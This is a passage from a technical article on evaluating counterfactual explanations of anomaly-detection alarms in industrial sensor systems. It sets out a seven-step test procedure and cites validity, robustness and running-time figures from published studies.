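A weaker and more realistic requirement is that similar alarms should get similar explanations. Amgoud and Cooper treat this as a criterion separate from the nine properties, and leave the robustness of their new types to future work. Even this requirement is hard to meet, as the leak between A and C shows. If an explanation must always name exactly one sensor, it has to switch from A to B at some point as the readings gradually change.

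### A test procedure

An engineer can test an explanation method before operators rely on it:

1. **Inject known faults.** Add leaks, sensor offsets, slow drifts and stuck sensors to a simulation or to recorded normal data. Vary their size, include two faults at once, and include harmless changes such as a new product.
2. **Check validity.** Run the detector on every counterfactual, and count separately the alarms for which the method returned nothing.
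3. **Repeat with noise.** Make perhaps 20 copies of each alarm with ordinary sensor noise, and record how often the explanation names the same sensor. Do the same for successive alarms from one event.
4. **Compare the explained sensor with the true one.** Include simple rivals, such as choosing the sensor with the largest residual or choosing one at random.
5. **Include false alarms and missed events.** For false alarms, check whether the explanation invents a convincing fault. For missed events, ask what would have triggered an alarm.
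6. **Retrain the detector.** Keep the old counterfactuals fixed and test them on several new versions that played no part in the search.
7. **Measure the running time.** Report the slowest cases as well as the average, on the computer that the control room will use.

The results need to stay separate, because one good figure can hide a bad one. On the wine data, 93.1% of the valid counterfactuals from a method called ROAR-LIME survived changes to the model, but only 72.8% had been valid to begin with. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore also report the product:

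$$1.00\times0.728\times0.931\approx0.678$$

Only about 68% of requests produced a counterfactual that was valid at first and stayed valid, a smaller share than the simple method of using the nearest recorded example achieved.

Published evaluations usually measure validity, the number of changed inputs and the size of the change. Sulem and colleagues added measures of plausibility and diversity, and Ji and colleagues added four formal properties of a repair, but neither set measures whether noise would change the explanation. According to the survey *What-If Explanations Over Time*, not all studies of time-series counterfactuals evaluate plausibility, and only some have begun testing their results with noise. The survey's software library includes measures of stability, so testing for it no longer requires much extra programming.

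Evaluations omit missed events even more often, because most methods start from an alarm. On the pump rig, the autoencoder missed 1,088 of 3,876 anomalous windows, and the evaluation of its explanations excluded them all. The study did report results for false alarms, which made up 1,573 of the 4,361 alarms. It gave no running time, although its search took 75,000 gradient steps. According to the survey, evolutionary methods take minutes to hours per explanation, too slow for an operator who has to decide during the alarm.
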